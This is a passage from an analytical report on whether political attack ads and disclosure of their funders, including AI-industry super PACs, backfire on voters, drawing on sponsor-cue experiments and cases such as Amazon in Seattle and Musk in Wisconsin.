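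When negative ads help a third candidate, an industry funder that only wants to defeat the author of a rule may be satisfied. But if the third candidate supports the same rule, the funder has replaced one opponent with another. Micah Lasher's win in the 2026 New York primary, where Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, may be an example of attack ads helping a third candidate.

A super PAC also differs from Lamberti in that it is not on the ballot. If it attacks one candidate without backing another, voters who resent the ad have no obvious candidate to punish. Experiments on ad sponsors suggest that voters may also resent an attack less when it comes from a super PAC than when it comes from a candidate.

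### Which attacks draw more backlash

Comparing the calm attack with the one the actor shouted gives the cleanest evidence on incivility, because the words were identical. In the two-candidate race, the attacker lost eight points by attacking calmly and 13.5 more when he was aggressive. In the three-candidate race, he lost only two points more by being aggressive than by being calm, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps the calm attack had already driven away most of the people willing to leave, since they had a pleasant alternative.

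Irrelevance seems to matter too, although it is harder to separate from rudeness. The Journalist's Resource summarises a study in which voters lowered their ratings of incumbents who made attacks that were both uncivil and irrelevant. Challengers who did the same suffered less. Reactions also varied by voter, since some people dislike uncivil messages and others don't mind them. But Lau and colleagues found no sign that attacks work better for challengers than for incumbents, so the difference may not hold generally.

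Earlier research reviewed by Galasso and colleagues suggests that voters react worse to attacks on an opponent's family or religion than to other attacks, and worse to a candidate who attacks first than to one who hits back. One well-known personal attack was a Republican ad in the 2005 race for governor of New Jersey, in which the Democratic candidate's former wife criticised him. Lau and colleagues say the ad backfired and helped turn a close race into an easy Democratic win, but they offer this as an anecdote, and nobody knows what the margin would have been without the ad.

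Relevance is a particular problem for an industry that attacks a candidate over something unrelated to its business. An AI investor who pays for an ad about immigration may have picked the subject because it polls well. Viewers will probably find the ad relevant enough, and it will look odd only if they know who paid for it.

The evidence is thinnest on whether false attack ads hurt the side that runs them. Polarization Research Lab reports that fact-checking effectively counters attack ads that contain misinformation. The ads persuade less because viewers stop believing the charge, but this does not show that viewers also turn against the side that made it. They plausibly do, and a funder would be unwise to assume otherwise.

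These findings offer rules of thumb at best. Lau and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the type of voter, the medium, the number of ads or whether the candidates were real, and found no consistent pattern. The archive of Democratic ads didn't support general theories any better. A campaign that wants to know whether an attack will offend people would do better to test it than to consult a list of forbidden tactics.

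### How much resistance cancels an ad

The field experiments measure the net effect on votes, so their average of 0.13 percentage points near a general election already accounts for backlash. That is 130 votes for every 100,000 people contacted, compared with about 3,200 for ballot measures.

Those figures exclude counter-mobilisation, because rival ads paid for by angry donors reach people whether or not they received the original message. Near a general election, the average campaign would backfire if the reaction were worth more than 130 votes per 100,000 people contacted. On a ballot measure, the reaction would have to be about 25 times as large.

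Negative ads usually persuade so little that even a modest backlash can cancel their effect, but the backlash is usually small too. Voters like the attacker slightly less, but the attacker loses hardly any votes. Bouton and colleagues found that Republican ads did not, on average, increase the number of Democratic donors. Most ads that fail in a prominent general election probably barely change the result.

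Heavy spending might change this if viewers grow tired of an ad or resent it. Lau and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of ads people saw and their opinion of the attacker, but an experiment can hardly reproduce two months of the same commercial. Coppock and colleagues found that ads worked about as well in battleground states, where people see far more of them, as elsewhere. So little evidence suggests that volume alone turns voters against an ad's sponsor. A campaign is more likely to lose many votes if it gives opponents something to campaign on, such as an attack that offends people or a funder they already dislike.

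## What voters do when they learn who paid for an ad

A campaign can lose votes over a disliked funder only if voters know who the funder is. Voters rely on information about who is speaking or paying, called a source cue, when they can't easily check the message itself. Someone who has never heard of a state senator can't tell whether she wasted public money, but may have a firm opinion of the company that paid for the ad accusing her.

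Learning who paid for an attack ad can turn viewers against the funder's message or the side it supports. They may discount the message, giving the accusation less weight because they suspect the funder's motives. Or they may turn against the side the ad is meant to help, which adds to backlash. Discounting can at most cancel the ad's effect, whereas backlash can win votes for the ad's target.

In the invented district, the ad took 1,200 votes from its target and 600 from the candidate it was meant to help. Setting donations aside, if half of the people the ad would have turned against its target ignore it once they learn who paid, it takes 600 votes from each candidate and helps neither. If more than half ignore it, the ad hurts the candidate it was meant to help more than its target, even though nobody holds the funder's identity against that candidate. So discounting can make an ad backfire,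 but only if the ad already causes some backlash or motivates the other side's voters.

### The same attack from different sponsors

In the standard experiment, researchers show randomly chosen people the same ad and change only the sponsor's name. In one that Brooks and Murov published in 2012, about 1,500 adults saw an attack ad from the opposing candidate, from a group they had never heard of, or with no named sponsor. The group's version caused less backlash than the candidate's.

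In *Attacks without Consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments and added political parties to the comparison. Candidates benefited when a party made the attack for them, and more when an outside group did. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, people had the least favourable impressions of the candidate when they thought the candidate had sponsored the ad, and the most favourable when they thought an outside group had. Viewers may not blame a candidate for an ad that somebody else paid for.

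Another 2012 experiment, by Weber, Dunaway and Johnson, included a well-known group, the National Rifle Association (NRA). Participants saw the same ad attributed to a candidate, the NRA or an invented group called Citizens for a Safer America. The ad was more persuasive coming from the invented group than from the candidate, apparently because viewers found the group more credible. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, singles out as a classic the finding that the invented group was as persuasive as the NRA even among people who liked the NRA.

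An ad from a well-known group can still be more credible than one from a politician. *Of dark clouds and silver linings* compared a real ad from the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, with a version edited so that Al Gore appeared to be the sponsor. Viewers found the Sierra Club version more credible, though they were slightly worse at identifying its sponsor.

People also react better to online ads from the other side of politics when the ads come from an apparently non-partisan group than when they openly carry a party's branding. *Online political adverts* (Stafford et al., 2024) found this in three experiments.

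Both AI networks advertise through groups of this kind, in ads that ArcaMax (2026) describes as generic. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The ad never explicitly mentioned AI, though it did say that Gober supported technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Most viewers were presumably in much the same position as participants in these experiments who saw an ad from an unknown group. But American Mission was praising a candidate, while most of the experiments tested attacks. Praise gives viewers less to resent, so a candidate probably gains less by leaving it to an outside group.

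### What a list of donors does

If a group benefits from being obscure, telling viewers who funds it should reduce that benefit. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) tested this with a real ad that American Crossroads ran against the Democrat Robin Carnahan in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. After 1,213 people watched the ad, some saw a list of the group's top five donors and the amounts they gave, and others read a news article about the group, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013).

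People who saw the ad with the list supported Carnahan more than people who saw it without the list. An article naming the top donors had no apparent effect. Dowling and Wichowsky compare the list to a nutrition label, which people use because it is short and looks objective. But an article saying that the group kept its donors secret reduced the ad's effect more than the list did.

Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, used a fictional ad and varied whether a candidate or a group had sponsored it, whether the group's money came from small or large donors, and whether people learned about the donors from news reports or from a disclaimer in the ad. The unknown group's attack worked better than the candidate's unless the group's donors were disclosed, in which case the two worked equally well.

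Disclosure did not favour small-donor groups over large-donor groups. This is awkward for reformers who hope it will reward groups with broad support, and it makes the discount harder to interpret. If viewers had been reacting to the power of rich donors, a group funded by ordinary people should have suffered less. Perhaps any list of donors reminds viewers that the ad is political and that somebody wanted them to see it. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about how viewers react when the donor belongs to an industry they particularly dislike.

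### The disclaimer test of 2016

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) give the fullest account of a disclosure experiment in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*. They recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each 40 cents. Participants read about a fictional state senate race between the incumbent, Mike Erickson, and his challenger, James Cook. They rated both men on a five-point scale, watched a professionally made attack ad against Erickson, and rated both again.

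The ad accused Erickson of voting for a $100 million tax credit for companies that moved jobs overseas and of raising his own pay twice. Only the ending varied. The paper reports five of the seven versions:

- no disclaimer at all
- the standard federal wording, naming an invented group called USA Forward as the payer
- the same wording with an added clause stating that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors"
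- a list of USA Forward's top donors, with amounts from $1.1 million to $3 million
- a statement that Cook had paid for and approved the ad

Erickson's rating fell by more than one point with every version of the ad. It fell least when Cook was the sponsor, and only that version differed clearly from the ad without a disclaimer. The drop also seemed smaller with the donor list, but that difference could have been chance. The standard disclaimer made no detectable difference.

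Only 16% of participants said they would vote for Erickson. His support was highest among people who saw Cook's own ad or the donor list, and in both groups it was clearly higher than among those who saw the admission of secrecy. Neither group differed clearly from people who saw the standard disclaimer or no disclaimer. If participants were split evenly among the seven versions, about 290 people saw each one, and a difference in Erickson's support would have to reach about six percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The study could easily have missed a modest effect of the donor list.

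Dowling and colleagues conclude that a donor list can reduce the influence of group advertising, and they suggest it as a reform. The vote result gives that conclusion some support. They also write that the attack was least effective with the donor list, but their own figures show that Erickson's rating fell least after Cook's ad. The safer reading is that a donor list reduces the effect of a group's attack to roughly that of a candidate's.

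The clause about secrecy did not weaken the ad, although an article about secrecy had weakened the American Crossroads ad three years earlier. Dowling and colleagues suspect that the clause was too subtle for the average voter. An article devoted to hidden donors emphasizes them far more than nine words at the end of a commercial do. The ad also attacked Erickson's "special interests", which may have made everyone think about political money before the disclaimer appeared.

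Election results don't settle whether hiding donors helps. Dowling and colleagues cite a count from the 2014 state elections by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. Nonprofits that hid their donors were on the winning side in 63% of the races they entered, compared with just under half for all independent groups. The nonprofits may have done better because they picked easier races.

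### Weakened or reversed

In all of these studies, disclosure at most weakens an attack. The Erickson ad shows this most directly, because participants rated him before and after seeing it. Even those who read that four donors had given the group a total of $8.6 million thought much less of Erickson after the ad than before it.

The other disclosure results compare people who learned about the donors with people who saw the same ad without learning about them. That comparison measures how much of the ad's effect disclosure removes. Only a comparison with people who saw no ad could show that the ad backfired. If an attack ad lowers support for its target by ten points, and by six when viewers also see a donor list, disclosure has removed four points of the effect, but the ad has still hurt its target.

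Ratings of the attacked candidate also show only part of an ad's effect on the race. Participants in the 2016 test also rated Cook a second time, but the paper gives detailed results only for Erickson and USA Forward. A donor list could have hurt Cook more than the ad hurt Erickson, but there is little sign that it did, since so few people were willing to vote for Erickson in any version.

People who saw the donor list rated USA Forward lowest, but not clearly lower than people who saw the standard disclaimer or the admission of secrecy. So the experiment doesn't show that naming donors damages a group's reputation either.

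### When a sponsor's name lowers support

Two other experiments come closer to a reversal, and both involve misleading names. The law professors Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia describe their experiment in *Don't trust the name on the PAC* (Salon, 2026). More than 650 people rated four proposed laws, then rated them again after learning that a PAC was sponsoring each one. The PAC's name matched the law's politics, clashed with them or gave no hint of a political position. For example, an environmental proposal might come from Save the Earth, Americans for Oil or Smith.

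When people who supported a law learned that its sponsor was a PAC whose name clashed with their politics, their support dropped sharply, even though they could read the law's text. Left-leaning participants liked a law to speed up work rights for refugees until they heard that a PAC called Building the Wall was behind it. When the sponsor was called Humane Treatment of Migrants, their ratings barely changed. People who identified more strongly with a party changed their ratings more.

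This is backlash, because the sponsor was promoting the law and the law lost support as a result. Unlike in the ad experiments, the PAC contributed only its name, so there was no commercial to win back the lost support. Asking people the same question twice within minutes can also lead them to change their answers to show that they noticed the new information.

*We Give Laws a Bad Name*, the paper behind the Salon article, also reports that a misleading name raised support for a law among people whose politics the name seemed to match. A law with a name like Building the Wall may lose left-leaning voters but gain right-leaning ones. An industry that voters of both parties distrust could not count on a similar gain.

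Funders therefore have a reason to choose dull names, and they seem to have learned this. Committees in ballot measure campaigns often take names that suggest a popular movement, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes", an example in Lesenyie's *Reading the Fine Print*. Lawmakers would struggle to stop them. In 2020, in *Doctors for a Healthy Montana v. Fox*, a federal court struck down a Montana law that required PACs to choose names identifying the economic or special interest of most of their contributors. A state law requiring American Mission to put "AI" in its name would probably face the same objection.

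The other experiment, reported in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007), studied campaigns by front groups, which companies set up under names that hide the companies' interests. Before exposure, the campaigns shifted opinion on the issue and improved the front group's image, but did not change the image of the hidden corporate sponsor. When the researchers then exposed the campaign as misleading, those gains disappeared and people thought worse of the sponsor.

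Once the company's role was exposed, the campaign lost its gains on the issue, as voters discounted its message completely. The campaign also backfired by damaging the company's reputation, since people who had never heard of the company's involvement would have had no reason to change their opinion of it. A company that cares mainly about winning one vote might accept that risk, but one that has to deal with the same public and lawmakers for years has more to lose.

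Participants learned who the sponsor was and that the sponsor had misled them, so they may have reacted mainly to the deception. A super PAC that reports its donors to the FEC is less disguised than a front group, but viewers of its ads may not see the difference, especially if a reporter or a rival candidate tells them who paid.

Pfau told PR Watch that the study could not predict how long the bad impression would last or whether it would change what consumers did. He also suggested that companies keep using front groups because the news media rarely expose them. Exposure seems more common for the AI super PACs, whose backers journalists have written about since the network's launch. Reading a message that prepared them for a front group's arguments also helped participants resist the campaign, which suggests that opponents benefit from naming the funder before the ads run.

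### How real campaigns differ from the experiments

Most of these studies used invented candidates. Lesenyie argues that people who know nothing about a candidate or an issue are easy to sway, so both the ad and the disclosure will seem to have more effect than they would in a real race. The American Crossroads ad was real, but probably few people taking an online survey knew much about Carnahan.

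The donors in the 2016 test were also invented, which probably biases the result the other way. Viewers had no opinion of "Ted Clayton" or the "MFG Corporation", so they learned only that a rich person or a company had paid for the ad. A famous billionaire or a company in the news could provoke a much stronger reaction, which is the main reason not to assume that disclosure always weakens an ad's effect without reversing it.

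Real viewers also have to notice the sponsor, and many don't. *One of these ads is not like the other* (2024) found that viewers could not tell whether a candidate or an outside group had sponsored a campaign ad, despite the disclaimers that federal law requires. In a policy brief on his experiments with state disclosure rules, Lesenyie reports that an ad with the standard federal-style disclaimer usually did no better or worse than one with no disclosure. He points out elsewhere that a disclosure typically takes up about five seconds of a 30-second ad, and that it can only matter if viewers are paying attention, can read it and recognise the donors. Experiments usually guarantee at least that participants are paying attention and can read the disclosure.

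Each participant in the 2016 test saw the ad once, while a voter in a contested district may see the same ad dozens of times. Repetition gives voters more chances to notice who paid, but it also exposes them to the attack more often. None of these studies shows which effect grows faster.

In the standard experiments, participants saw a donor list once and then answered questions, with no opponent arguing back. That is perhaps the most important difference from a real race, where the candidate under attack can name the funder in ads, debates and fundraising emails for months, and can tell voters what the funder supposedly wants in return. Whether a rival has the money to repeat this information may then matter more than what the disclaimer contains.

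Lesenyie's own experiment at least included opposing arguments. He showed 327 students at a large university in the western United States real ads about three California ballot measures, on taxes, publicly owned utilities and labels for genetically modified food. Some ads named a major funder, and some students first read a newspaper editorial that took the opposite side. In a separate survey, he had measured how trustworthy and knowledgeable people thought the funders and newspapers were.

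The editorial was associated with a change in support in every case. Naming a credible funder sometimes helped an ad counter what people had learned from the editorial, but the effect was inconsistent and fairly small. The students were young, mostly liberal and unusually well informed about politics, so the effect sizes may not apply to the electorate. Because Lesenyie focused on trusted funders, his results also don't show how much naming a distrusted one would reduce support.

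### Arguments and sources

In a 2019 article on how interest groups influence public opinion, the political scientist Andreas Dür concluded that arguments matter more than their sources. The editorial's larger effect fits that conclusion, and so does the 2016 disclaimer test. In that test, the accusation that Erickson had helped companies send jobs abroad accounted for most of the ad's effect, and the name at the end changed it only a little.

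Sheppard and Moshirnia's participants behaved differently. They had the text of each law and still changed their minds about it because of a name, probably because of how much they could infer from that name. USA Forward could belong to anybody, but people could tell from Building the Wall which political side wanted the law, which gave them reason to suspect a catch they had missed.

How much people care about a subject should also matter. Pfau and colleagues draw on a long line of psychology research in which people who care little about a subject judge a message by shortcuts such as who sent it, while people who care more examine the argument. But Sheppard and Moshirnia found the largest swings among strong partisans, who presumably care more than most. Research on other kinds of source is also inconsistent. *When do sources persuade*, which looks at trust in news media, describes its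 findings as mixed.

An industry with a good argument can therefore still persuade voters who know it is the source, at least when its name doesn't signal which side it is on. These experiments don't show whether "AI" has come to signal a side.

### No test of AI companies as sponsors

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when told that a real AI or technology company, or its executives, paid for a political ad. The closest case is Telanova Technologies, an invented firm listed fourth among USA Forward's donors, which had supposedly given $1.1 million. People saw it listed with three other donors, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

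Two studies of AI labels tested how people respond to learning how a message was made, not who paid for it. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found that a notice saying an ad had used AI made viewers more mistrustful of the message, even when the ad contained no AI-generated content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Viewers' opinions of AI-made ads may not predict how they react to ads funded by the AI industry, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may still object to its maker spending money to influence who is elected to Congress.

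Researchers could test directly, and at little cost, how voters respond to learning who paid for an ad. They could randomly assign voters in a district to see no political ad, a real American Mission ad with its ordinary disclaimer, the same ad with the network's main donors named, or the ad followed by an opponent's reply about those donors. They would need to ask voters about every candidate in the race and about AI rules, then ask again some weeks later. Repeating the test with a Jobs and Democracy PAC ad, naming its donors from Anthropic's staff, would show whether voters treat AI money differently when it supports regulation.

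## When the funder becomes the opponent's main charge

A candidate facing heavy outside spending can make the funder a campaign issue and ask people to vote against whoever is paying. This could do more damage than the donor lists in the disclosure experiments, which at most weakened an attack ad, because the accusation targets the candidate the money is supposed to help.

Votes that a campaign loses because opponents attack its funder count as counter-mobilisation. These losses can be large only if somebody pays to spread the accusation or the press spreads it for free.

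### Corporate, distant or large

People who complain about "outside money" may mean that it comes from a company, that it comes from people who live elsewhere, or that there is too much of it. Campaigns usually make all three complaints at once, but one can be true without the others. A local billionaire's gift, for example, can be enormous but neither corporate nor from elsewhere. Greg and Anna Brockman's contributions to Leading the Future are large and come from outside nearly every district where the network advertises, but strictly speaking they aren't corporate.

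An experiment with 390 people tested these complaints separately. Participants chose between invented candidates for governor whose total funds, average donation, largest donor and share of out-of-state money varied at random. Raising a large total didn't hurt a candidate. Participants avoided candidates who depended heavily on one donor, had a high average donation or got most of their money from other states. They also avoided candidates whose largest donor was a corporation, but the sample had three times as many Democrats as Republicans, so that result may not hold for the whole electorate.

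Half of the participants also learned each candidate's party, ideology and experience. Among them, the only effect of funding that remained was the preference for home-state money, at about a third of its original strength. The same preference appeared when participants voted on four ballot proposals, where no other detail about funding had a clear effect overall. Complaints that a funder is from out of state may therefore be more durable than complaints about how much it spent, though the experiment is too small to confirm this.

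Americans are also more suspicious of political money from organisations than from individuals. In a 2012 national survey, a bare majority thought it at least somewhat corrupt for an individual to give a candidate $5,000, and two-thirds thought so when the money came from a corporation or a union. The pattern was the same for a $1 million independent expenditure. Republicans were more suspicious of union money and Democrats of corporate money. But the political scientist Michelangelo Landgrave says in CU Boulder's *Voters’ dislike of PAC donations cuts across political lines* (2025) that, in preliminary results, even Republicans seem to accept union PACs, perhaps because people see unions as run from the bottom up.

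### What funding does to a candidate

*Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations* (Dowling and Miller, 2017) reports two survey experiments that randomly varied who had funded an invented candidate. People rated him more highly when most of his money came from individuals than when most came from interest groups. When he paid for his own campaign, only voters from his own party rated him more highly for having earned the money in the private sector rather than inherited it. An AI founder who runs for office might therefore get some credit for having earned a fortune, but one who funds someone else's campaign probably looks more like an interest group.

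Wood (2022), in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, tested whether candidates lose votes in a primary when their donors are hidden. In the first of two experiments, 504 people read about two women seeking an open state senate seat. Julia Johnson matched the participant's position on a scale from liberal to conservative, and Pearl Conley was usually 20 points more extreme. Some participants also saw grades from nonpartisan transparency advocates. Johnson got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported her. Conley got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required.

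Participants who saw no grades put their likelihood of voting for Johnson at 54.8 out of 100, on average. Those who saw the grades put it at 45.6, and they were about four points more likely to vote for Conley. Johnson lost support over legal spending by groups she didn't control. However, a rival's accusation differs from a C given by neutral experts, because the grade gives people a way to judge the information and the rival wants their vote.

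In Wood's second experiment, 1,490 people chose between candidates who differed in nine ways, including their positions on immigration and sex education. Participants were six percentage points more likely to pick a candidate who discouraged support from anonymous donors than one who had such support. The preference was similar among Republicans and Democrats, and it mostly held even when people disagreed with the candidate's policies. Participants were 12 points less likely to pick a candidate who had broken campaign finance rules.

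Both of Wood's experiments were about primaries, where voters can't choose by party. In a general election, party matters more to voters than disclosure does, according to a 2019 study of dark money by Rhodes and colleagues that Wood cites. An accusation about funding should therefore do the most harm in primaries, where ads also tend to persuade more people. In the spring of 2026, the charge of hiding donors would have fitted Public First's super PACs better than Leading the Future's.

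Fewer studies examine where a donor lives than what kind of donor it is. In a master's thesis, Riggs found that people trusted a candidate less and were less likely to vote for them after learning about outside funding. The effect was smaller when people already felt neutral or positive about the candidate. An accusation of outside funding may therefore hurt a popular incumbent less than a newcomer.

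### Refusing the money

Candidates can also try to benefit from the accusation by refusing PAC money. In a 2020 national survey experiment, *Do candidates benefit from rejecting PAC contributions?*, voters were more likely to trust, donate to and vote for candidates who refused it. Republicans and Democrats both penalised candidates who accepted the money.

Dudley and Neff (2025), in *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, found smaller benefits from refusing PAC money. They showed 1,666 online workers a profile of an invented presidential primary candidate who had either taken $9,446,128 from PACs or refused PAC funds. Refusing made the candidate look more ethical and more capable of winning, but most of the differences were slight. The only impression that reversed was whether the candidate cared more about donors than voters. White candidates gained the most from refusing, while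 the Black woman had no detectable gain. The experiment did not ask people how they would vote.

Landgrave makes the stronger claim that voters weigh a candidate's stance on PAC money as heavily as the candidate's position on gun control. If they voted that way, many more candidates would presumably refuse the money, but only 44 did in 2020, 43 of them Democrats. At least some candidates can afford to refuse, since small donors often replace 70% to 80% of what a candidate gives up, according to CU Boulder. Landgrave doubts that small donors could do this for everyone.

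In real elections for open House seats from 1996 to 2002, candidates with more PAC funding did better, according to Dudley and Neff, who cite Alexander's *Good Money and Bad Money* (2005). Because of the selection problem, that correlation doesn't show that voters are indifferent to the money.

A candidate can return a PAC's cheque but can't stop a super PAC from buying ads. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April 2026 advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to reject Leading the Future's support. Those Democrats could only disown the support in public. Doing so might blunt the accusation, but no experiment described here tested whether voters credit a candidate for disowning ads that keep running.

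### Polls about AI money

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that many voters dislike political money and are wary of the AI industry. In *Poll*, Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) reported that Politico's own survey found broad public scepticism about AI and cryptocurrency. In the same survey, 41% of respondents said special interest groups have too much influence over politics, 23% said the right amount and 12% said too little. These answers suggest that some people may be receptive to attacks on a campaign's funder, but they don't show how many would change their vote over it.

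Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,036 voters in October 2025. Issue One's *Campaign Finance* (2025) reports that 24% chose money in politics from a list of issues, compared with 45% who chose jobs and the economy. Respondents could choose more than one issue. The 24% share is modest, especially since the sponsor would have liked a higher one.

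The most direct comparison comes from *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), published a month before the midterms by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. It reported a poll in which voters in key states objected more to money from the AI industry than to money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, and it highlighted a warning that candidates should seek the industry's support "at their own peril".

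Polls like this overstate the effect on votes, partly because respondents can disapprove of a funder without giving anything up. Respondents also learn from the question who paid, which many of them would otherwise never have known, and are asked to think about the funding alone. Many of those who say they are less likely to support a candidate backed by the AI industry were never going to support that candidate.

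Suppose 45 in every 100 voters say that backing from the AI industry would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. If 30 of them already planned to vote for the other party, only 15 votes are at risk. Even if all 15 hear the accusation, the candidate loses only three votes if the other 12 stay loyal to their party.

Pollsters would get a better estimate by telling only a random half of respondents about the AI money before asking everyone how they plan to vote. Even then, the sponsor would choose the wording and decide whether to publish the result.

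### Amazon in Seattle, 2019

In May 2018 Seattle's city council voted unanimously to tax the city's largest employers $275 a year per employee. Amazon had paused planning for a new office tower in protest, and businesses began collecting signatures for a referendum. The council repealed the tax within a month.

All seven district seats on Seattle's city council were up for election in November 2019. Amazon gave roughly $450,000 to the local chamber of commerce's political committee, then another $1 million in mid-October, as ballots were being mailed. The second gift became national news. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, criticised it. Kshama Sawant, a socialist council member who had campaigned for years to tax Amazon, made it central to the end of her campaign. The committee had endorsed a candidate in each district, and five of the seven lost.

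There were too few public polls of the district races to compare voters' views before and after Amazon's $1 million gift, so the August primary is a better guide. In all seven districts, the candidate who finished first in August also won in November. Two of the committee's five losing candidates would probably have lost without the gift, because their opponents had taken about half of the primary vote long before it arrived.

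Sawant's race looks more like a backfire. She won only about 37% in August, a poor result for an incumbent, and on election night she trailed the committee's candidate, Egan Orion, by about eight points before winning by about four. But late-counted ballots in Seattle usually favour the left, and Sawant came from behind the same way in 2013. Nearly everyone voted after the gift became news, so comparing early and late ballots doesn't show its effect either.

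More than half of registered voters turned out, which is high for a council election. Anger at Amazon may have contributed. The unions also spent heavily, and the city gives residents vouchers that let them donate public money to candidates. Both may have raised turnout too, but nobody has separated these effects.

The new council passed two laws against Amazon's interests. In January 2020 it banned election spending by companies with more than a small share of foreign ownership, which covered Amazon. In July it passed a payroll tax on big employers that it expected to raise more than $200 million a year, over four times as much as the tax the city had repealed. The only two votes against the payroll tax came from the two winners the chamber's committee had backed, so Amazon's spending gained it very little on the outcome it cared about most. However, the pandemic had damaged the city's budget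 by then, and a council elected without Amazon's donation might have passed the same tax.

### Musk in Wisconsin, 2025

Wisconsin's supreme court election on 1 April 2025 would decide whether liberals or conservatives held the court's majority. Elon Musk began urging people to vote for the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, in January, shortly after Musk's company Tesla sued the state over a law that stops carmakers from selling directly to customers. Groups that Musk funded started advertising and canvassing in February, and he and the groups together spent more than $20 million. In late March one of the groups offered voters $100 each to sign a petition against "activist judges". Two days before the election, Musk handed out two $1 million cheques at a rally in Green Bay.

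State Democrats held a series of events called "People v. Musk", and Susan Crawford, the liberal candidate, called her opponent "Elon Schimel" in their debate. Musk was easier for Democrats to run against because voters already knew him. In a Marquette Law School poll in late February, well over half of voters had no opinion of Crawford and more than a third had none of Schimel, but more than half had an unfavourable view of Musk.

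Crawford won by ten points. There were few public polls of the race, and most came late or from partisan pollsters, so they can't show whether Schimel lost ground as Musk's role grew. The previous contest for the court, in 2023, gives a baseline:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the liberal | 1.02 million | 1.30 million |
| Votes for the conservative | 0.82 million | 1.06 million |
| Liberal's winning margin | 11 points | 10 points |

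In 2023, without Musk, liberals had won by slightly more. Schimel got more votes than the winner had that year, which suggests that conservatives' spending, or the attention the race received, brought people out. Liberal turnout rose by nearly as large a proportion, so Musk's money may have mobilised both sides and had little net effect. But the national mood had also changed. President Trump had just taken office, and Musk was leading an unpopular drive to cut the federal government. Some people who voted against Musk were probably voting against those cuts and would have done so even if he had spent nothing in Wisconsin.

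Comparing Crawford's win with another race on the same ballot helps account for the national mood. Jill Underly, whom Democrats supported for state schools superintendent, won by about six points, roughly four fewer than Crawford. That gap could reflect the accusation about Musk, the quality of the candidates or the much heavier spending on Crawford's behalf. But if Musk drew out Democrats who also voted for Underly, the comparison understates how much he hurt his own candidate.

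Total spending reached about $100 million, roughly double the record set in 2023. Some, but not all, of the money on Crawford's side was surely a response to Musk. Students Demand Action's *Victory for Gun Safety* reports that the gun control group Everytown put nearly $1 million into ads for her. Everytown had already spent on court races in other states, so it might well have bought these ads without Musk's involvement. Crawford's side had billionaire donors too, including George Soros and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, who gave to the state Democratic Party. Crawford won even though Republicans publicised those gifts.

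### Famous funders whose candidates won

Amazon and Musk were both famous and spent large sums in the last weeks before the vote. Their opponents had the money or press attention to keep talking about the spending. The funders had an obvious stake in the result, so opponents could easily explain what the money was for.

Funders have also won when opponents attacked their spending. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, and gave away $1 million a day to swing-state voters before the election. Democrats complained loudly, but Trump won every swing state, including Wisconsin. The same year, AIPAC's super PAC spent more than $14 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and more than $8 million against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri. Both made the group's money a central issue in their Democratic primaries, and both lost.

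Bowman and Bush had other weaknesses, so their defeats don't prove that the accusation failed to win them votes. But the losses make it hard to argue that naming an unpopular funder is enough to beat heavy spending. Even if voters find AI money more objectionable than AIPAC's, AI-backed candidates could still win many races.

Seattle and Wisconsin are well known partly because the funders lost, and neither race had a clean comparison without the money. The Wisconsin results are consistent with either a backfire of a few points or none. In Seattle, the best evidence of a backfire comes from a single district. Opponents of the AI networks also have a disadvantage that Sawant and Crawford didn't. Most voters probably don't know who Greg Brockman is, so a campaign has to explain that before it can run against him.

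## Industry spending on ballot measures

Voters in Seattle and Wisconsin who turned against a candidate backed by Amazon or Elon Musk may have had reasons other than the spending, such as the candidate's record or national politics. Fewer such reasons apply to a ballot measure, because voters decide on the rule itself and no party label appears beside "yes" or "no". The company paying for the ads also usually has an obvious stake in the result.

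Defeating a ballot measure also achieves what an industry cares about most, because it stops the rule itself, at least until somebody tries again.

Ballot measures are the cleanest test of how industry spending affects voters, but they are not experiments. Parties, unions and newspapers also endorse sides, and voters who know little about a proposal may follow them. As in candidate races, a defeat for the industry does not prove that its spending backfired.

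### Does the money win votes?

According to *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann, 2005), older studies mostly found that supporters' spending had little effect on whether ballot measures passed. If spending affected the outcome at all, it did so by helping opponents defeat measures.

The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber gave the best-known version of this view in *The Populist Paradox* (1999). She compared spending by economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, with spending by citizen groups. Business spending did little to pass measures that would narrowly benefit the business, while spending by citizen groups seemed to help more. Gerber also surveyed 156 groups that had been active in ballot campaigns. Many said they had backed measures mainly to send legislators a signal, draw attention to a cause or respond to their members, all of which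 a losing campaign can do.

If Gerber is right, companies can't easily get new laws passed by spending on ballot measures, but they may be able to block laws they dislike, which would suit an industry that wants to stay unregulated.

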